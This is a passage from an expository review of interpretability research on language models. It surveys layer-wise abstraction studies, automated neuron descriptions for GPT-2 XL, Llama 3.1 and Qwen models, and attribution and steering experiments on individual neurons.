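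Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, tested for abstract patterns instead of meanings. For example, "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" both follow the rule ABBA but share no words. The researchers trained a classifier on sequences from one vocabulary to recognise such rules from what each layer adds to the residual stream, then tested it on sequences from a different one. It did best in the middle layers, where the identity of the words was harder to recover. In Gemma 3 12B, removing the attention heads they had identified as combining information reduced accuracy on reasoning problems more than removing heads at random. Heads of this type were most common in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, their main model.

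The attention-head results apply less well to a search for neurons, which are in the MLP layers. When Zhang, Shen and colleagues analysed the MLP layers without attention, the scores rose gradually towards the later middle layers instead of peaking in the middle. They computed these scores while the model solved only ten maths problems.

Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) found a similar pattern in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*. In six OPT and Pythia models, simple classifiers recovered properties related to meaning best from the middle layers. The layers that best predicted the brain activity of people listening to podcasts were 40–70% of the way through the model, while next-token predictions kept improving until the last layer.

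The two studies have opposite findings about the geometry, though. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent ways in which a layer's vectors vary. Cheng and colleagues found that it peaks in the middle layers, while Zhang, Shen and colleagues found that it falls there, and each team took its result as a sign of abstraction. Both could be right, because one team measured it on random snippets of text and the other on a model working through maths problems. If so, neither a high nor a low dimension is enough to identify the abstract layers. Cheng and colleagues concluded that high dimension is a by-product of learning rich features, because random features of equally high dimension predicted brain activity poorly.

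Gemma 3 4B does not show the expected peak in abstract features in its middle layers. Chlapanis and colleagues counted the features in each layer that were active for at least five nouns from one broad category, such as social life or inner states. The count rose slightly after layer 15, stayed level and then jumped in the last layer. The method may explain part of this, because the result depends heavily on where in a sentence one measures. The team recorded activations just before the noun appeared, when the model was about to predict it, so they counted features that help choose the next word as well as features for what the text means.

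In 2026 Gurnee and other researchers at Anthropic introduced another way to compare layers in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens estimates how small changes to the residual stream at one layer would alter the model's final output, and translates the result into tokens. Dehaene and Naccache write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the contents the model can report lie within a band of intermediate layers. This is consistent with Nanda's advice, but it concerns what a model can put into words, which need not be abstract. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) explains that the lens maps internal vectors to tokens, so a word as concrete as "bridge" would count as reportable, and a concept that no single token expresses could be hard to see.

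Outsiders can now make such comparisons on fairly recent models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides dictionaries for every layer of seven of Alibaba's open Qwen models, with 1.7 billion to 35 billion parameters, and Neuronpedia hosts a feature browser for one of them. These dictionaries cover only the residual stream. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds dictionaries trained on the output of the MLP layers, which is closer to the neurons.

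The Qwen-Scope dictionaries are also much smaller than Sonnet's, with roughly 32,000 to 128,000 features each. Templeton and colleagues found that a dictionary with N working features becomes more likely than not to include a concept when the concept appears about once in every N tokens. If that rule holds for Qwen, a dictionary with 65,000 working features would tend to miss any concept that appears less than about once in 65,000 tokens. Someone looking for a rare abstract concept might then not find it in any layer, and so not learn where the model represents it.

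## Neurons with machine-written descriptions, from GPT-2 XL to Llama 3.1

Neurons are already part of the model, so a search for them does not depend on having a large enough dictionary. But a large model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, too many for people to examine by hand. So in 2023 an OpenAI team had GPT-4 describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, the model Nanda had recommended for this search.

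### Explain, simulate, score

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 receives the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, along with the activation on each token, and writes a short explanation. A second copy of GPT-4 receives only that explanation and some text, and predicts the activation on each token. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for an explanation that doesn't help.

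The team also devised a stricter score. They replaced the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the model's output changed (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*, lecture notes). This took too much compute to run on every neuron, so they mostly relied on the correlation.

OpenAI's results looked at the time like a good reason to give up on neurons. Just over 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI reported that most of those neurons were "not very interesting". The average score was 0.151. Scores fell with depth and were lower for larger models, so the method worked worse in the kind of model Nanda wanted people to search. In layer 10, directions that the team had optimised to be easy to explain averaged 0.718, while the neurons averaged 0.147.

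OpenAI also found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 failed to explain. The paper's credits mention neurons for similes, a "pattern break" neuron and a "don't stop" neuron. One researcher found the simile neurons by comparing neurons' activations with a table that predicts them from the current token alone. If the table predicts a neuron's activations badly, the neuron probably depends on context. No particular words mark a break in a pattern, so a neuron that really detects one would suit problem 9.2 well. Simile neurons are a less certain fit, because most similes contain "like" or "as".

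### Why a high score is not enough

For the people-counting neuron, the explanations "numbers" and "numbers of people" would get nearly the same score if they were tested on strongly activating texts and a few random ones, because neither kind of text contains many numbers that count other things.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the GPT-2 XL explanations more strictly. They checked whether a neuron activates on all and only the texts that refer to the concept in its explanation. They also intervened on neurons to see whether the model uses them to represent that concept. Even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the interventions showed little or no causal effect.

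OpenAI had acknowledged part of this problem. Its explanations describe what activates a neuron but not what effect it then has. For example, a neuron that fires on full stops could be signalling that a capital letter comes next or counting sentences. Atkinson and Feucht add that many of the best-scoring explanations are extremely vague. A GPT-2 XL explanation is therefore a reason to look at a neuron, but weak evidence of what the neuron represents.

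### Descriptions for Llama 3.1

The research lab Transluce improved the method and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta model with 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described all 458,752 neurons for about five cents each. Llama's gated neurons can activate negatively as well as positively, so each neuron has two descriptions, one for each sign. The two can be related. For example, one neuron's strongest positive activations include one on "east" in "east coast", and its strongest negative activations are on places in the Pacific Northwest.

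For each sign, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o-mini wrote 25 candidate descriptions. A second fine-tuned model used each candidate to predict activations on five random texts and 20 strongly activating texts that the first model had not seen, and the candidate with the best score was kept. Choi and colleagues show five candidates for one neuron in the last layer. The concept "Mentions of stability, reliability" scored 0.08, while a spelling pattern, given as a list of word fragments including "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86.

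On 100 random neurons, these descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55, even though the expert could revise them to raise the score. When an ordinary Llama 70B model made the predictions, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. The absolute scores depend heavily on the predicting model, so the rise from OpenAI's 0.151 is not all due to better descriptions. Choi and colleagues also warn that their fine-tuned predictor may have learned patterns that make no sense to people.

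The average score fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose again. In layers 14 to 18 the scores formed two clusters, so the middle of this model seems to contain one group of neurons that are easy to describe and another that are not. Someone searching for neurons in these layers can start with the group that is easy to describe.

The descriptions still come from the strongest activations, and Transluce's own tools found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. The descriptions can also miss what a neuron contributes to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports a neuron in layer 28 that adds "John" to the residual stream, both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. The neuron's Transluce description does not mention John.

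### Measuring what a neuron contributes

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues combined Transluce's descriptions with a method for finding the neurons that matter for a particular answer. They wanted to know how few neurons could account for a model's behaviour, which depended greatly on where they measured. Many earlier comparisons between neurons and dictionary features had used the output of the MLP layer, where each coordinate mixes contributions from all the layer's neurons. Arora and colleagues measured activations before the down-projection, the step that adds these contributions together, so each number still belonged to one neuron. The resulting circuits were about 100 times smaller.

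They ranked the neurons by attribution, which estimates how much each one contributes to a chosen score. For subject–verb agreement, the score was the model's preference for the correct verb form over the wrong one. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 after "The parents" and 0.5 after "The parent", and each unit of activation adds 0.4 to the model's preference for "are" over "is". The neuron's attribution is then (2 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6.

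The 0.4 is hard to estimate because the effect passes through many nonlinear steps. The usual method averages the effect over several points between the two inputs. Arora and colleagues instead held the attention pattern, the rescaling steps and part of each gate fixed at their values for the sentence, so they could estimate it in a single pass. They used this simplified model only to choose neurons, and tested the choice on the original model.

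They chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types, and tested them on 40 new pairs. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly when the others were set to their average activations. When those 200 were set to their averages instead, the preference almost disappeared. Dictionary features needed circuits of about the same size. The model's attention worked normally throughout, so the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism.

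Some of these neurons respond to more than a word ending. One in layer 17 fires on plural words in several languages, including English "EVs" and a plural Russian adjective. The machine-written description of its positive activations mentions "words indicating qualities or categories", while the description of its negative activations mentions a plural suffix. A search for "plural" would therefore have found the neuron, but under the wrong sign. In sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", neurons that register whether the subject is plural were generally in the middle layers, and those that prepare the verb were near the end, as Elhage and colleagues' account of the layers would predict.

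### The capital of the state containing Dallas

To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model has to connect Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin. Anthropic researchers had traced these steps in one of their own models using learned features. Arora and colleagues repeated the analysis with the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. After excluding 12 neurons that were active on every task, they kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. This left 257 neurons. They picked 23 of these by hand because their descriptions were particularly meaningful. The 23 fell into six groups that matched Anthropic's.

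They then multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. Llama's layers run from 0 to 31.

| Group | Layers of its neurons | Did steering change the top answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 3, 4, 13, 16, 19, 20 | yes |
| State | 0, 2, 4, 19, 21, 21 | no |
| Dallas | 0, 5 | yes |
| Texas | 6, 21 | yes |
| Say a capital | 17, 21, 23, 23 | yes |
| Say Austin | 30, 31, 31 | yes |

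The changes matched the labels. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. But steering the "state" neurons did not change the top answer, even though their descriptions are as plausible as the others and they passed the same attribution threshold. Other neurons may carry the same information, or the model may not need the general idea of a state once it has identified Texas.

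Anyone who picks 23 neurons out of 257 by hand while knowing which groups to expect will probably find something that looks like those groups. The steering is much better evidence than the grouping, though the researchers also chose the factor for each group and tested only one question.

They tested one neuron more widely, the "say a capital" neuron with the highest attribution in layer 23. Its description is about the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Across 50 questions of the same form, they scaled its activation from zero to twice its normal value. Changing this neuron alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most questions. This is unusually strong causal evidence for a single neuron. But because the questions all have the same form, the test does not show whether the neuron represents the idea of a capital city or just helps produce the name of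 one.

A search of the central half of the model, layers 8 to 23, would have found 12 of the 23 neurons in this circuit, including one of the two "Texas" neurons, three of the six "state" neurons and all four "say a capital" neurons. A search of the central third, layers 11 to 21, would have found ten and missed the neuron in layer 23. The neurons in the middle layers are not obviously more abstract than the rest, because some of the early neurons are less tied to wording than one might expect. The "state" neuron in layer 2 is multilingual, and a "Dallas" neuron in layer 5 responds to various places in Texas.

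### Temperature and last digits

The antonym task from the same paper comes closer to problem 9.2. Arora and colleagues asked the model for the opposites of "big", "small", "fast", "slow", "hot" and "cold" in nine languages, and looked for neurons whose contribution depended on the meaning of the word. One neuron in layer 16 tracks "hot", and another in layer 14 tracks temperature, the scale that "hot" and "cold" share. They found neurons for such scales only in the middle layers.

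The temperature neuron is perhaps the best match in Llama for what Nanda described. It covers opposite meanings in nine languages, so no single word can explain it, and it lies almost exactly halfway through the model. But the experiment tested only three scales (size, speed and temperature), so a neuron for weather or physical sensation could also have passed.

The paper also uses 10,000 addition problems to examine neurons that track the last digit of a sum. In 99.9% of comparisons, one neuron in layer 21 contributed more for a sum ending in 1 than for a sum ending in another digit, but its description is about the word "and" before lists. The last digit of the answer doesn't have to appear in the question, so the neuron must reflect something the model has worked out. All the last-digit neurons the paper lists are in layer 19 or later, which makes sense if they help to write the answer.

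### How many neurons are readable?

By late 2026 several researchers were arguing that single neurons had been written off too early. That October, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalled that the 2023 OpenAI project had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who started that project, now estimates that about 90% of neurons in the newer Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. The estimate is preliminary and depends on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata would call that a single job with offshoots, though the neuron responds partly to a spelling and partly to an idea.

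In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's colleagues at the company Goodfire (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) then studied another Qwen model. They had AI agents run experiments on each neuron before describing it. Using the descriptions, a second model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. But random text is an easy comparison, since even a description as broad as "numbers" would score well for the people-counting neuron. In a harder test, a model wrote new text from the description, and some of that text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

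Tigges and colleagues also addressed the worry about weak activations by removing the weakest 92.2% of activations on each token, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. This suggests that descriptions based on strong activations cover most of what matters, at least in that model. A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest 21.5%, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons. Larger models therefore need a smaller share of their neurons on each token, but anyone trying to understand one token has more neurons to read.

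Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. So a neuron may respond to unrelated texts and still make a fairly clear contribution each time, as the "John" neuron does. For neurons that do have several meanings, *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses several AI agents instead of a single pass over the examples.

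### Looking for a people-counting neuron today

People searching for neurons no longer have to start with GPT-2 XL. *exploring llama 3 8b mlp neurons* provides a viewer for texts that strongly activate neurons in Llama 3 8B, including one that responds to mentions of derivatives. In November 2026, Neuronpedia announced a much larger collection of 8.6 million neurons from nine models, along with 1.3 million community explanations. Even if each explanation covered a different neuron, about 85% of the neurons would have none.

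Neuronpedia can search the wording of neuron descriptions, or run a text through a model and show what responds. Running a text is probably better here, because the descriptions missed "John" and mostly missed the last digits. For example, one could run "The crash killed 12" and "The crash destroyed 12" and look for neurons that are active on the number only in the first sentence. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to select neurons for a concept, based on their strongest examples, their descriptions and a readout of what each neuron adds to the output.

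The closest candidate among the Llama neurons that Arora and colleagues list is in layer 26, outside the central half of the model. The description of its negative activations mentions counts of "sisters", while that of its positive activations mentions verbs. It appeared in the circuit for subject–verb agreement, on sentences that contain no counts, so its role there may have more to do with plurals than with people. The description is the only evidence that it responds to numbers of people, and the mention of sisters may come from a riddle about how many sisters a girl has. People often use this riddle to test chatbots, and half of the texts behind the descriptions came from chatbot conversations. Comparing the neuron's activations on "two sisters", "two nurses" and "two cars" in ordinary sentences could help separate these explanations. The two Gemma dictionary features with labels about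 numbers of people match more closely by description, but neither is a neuron.
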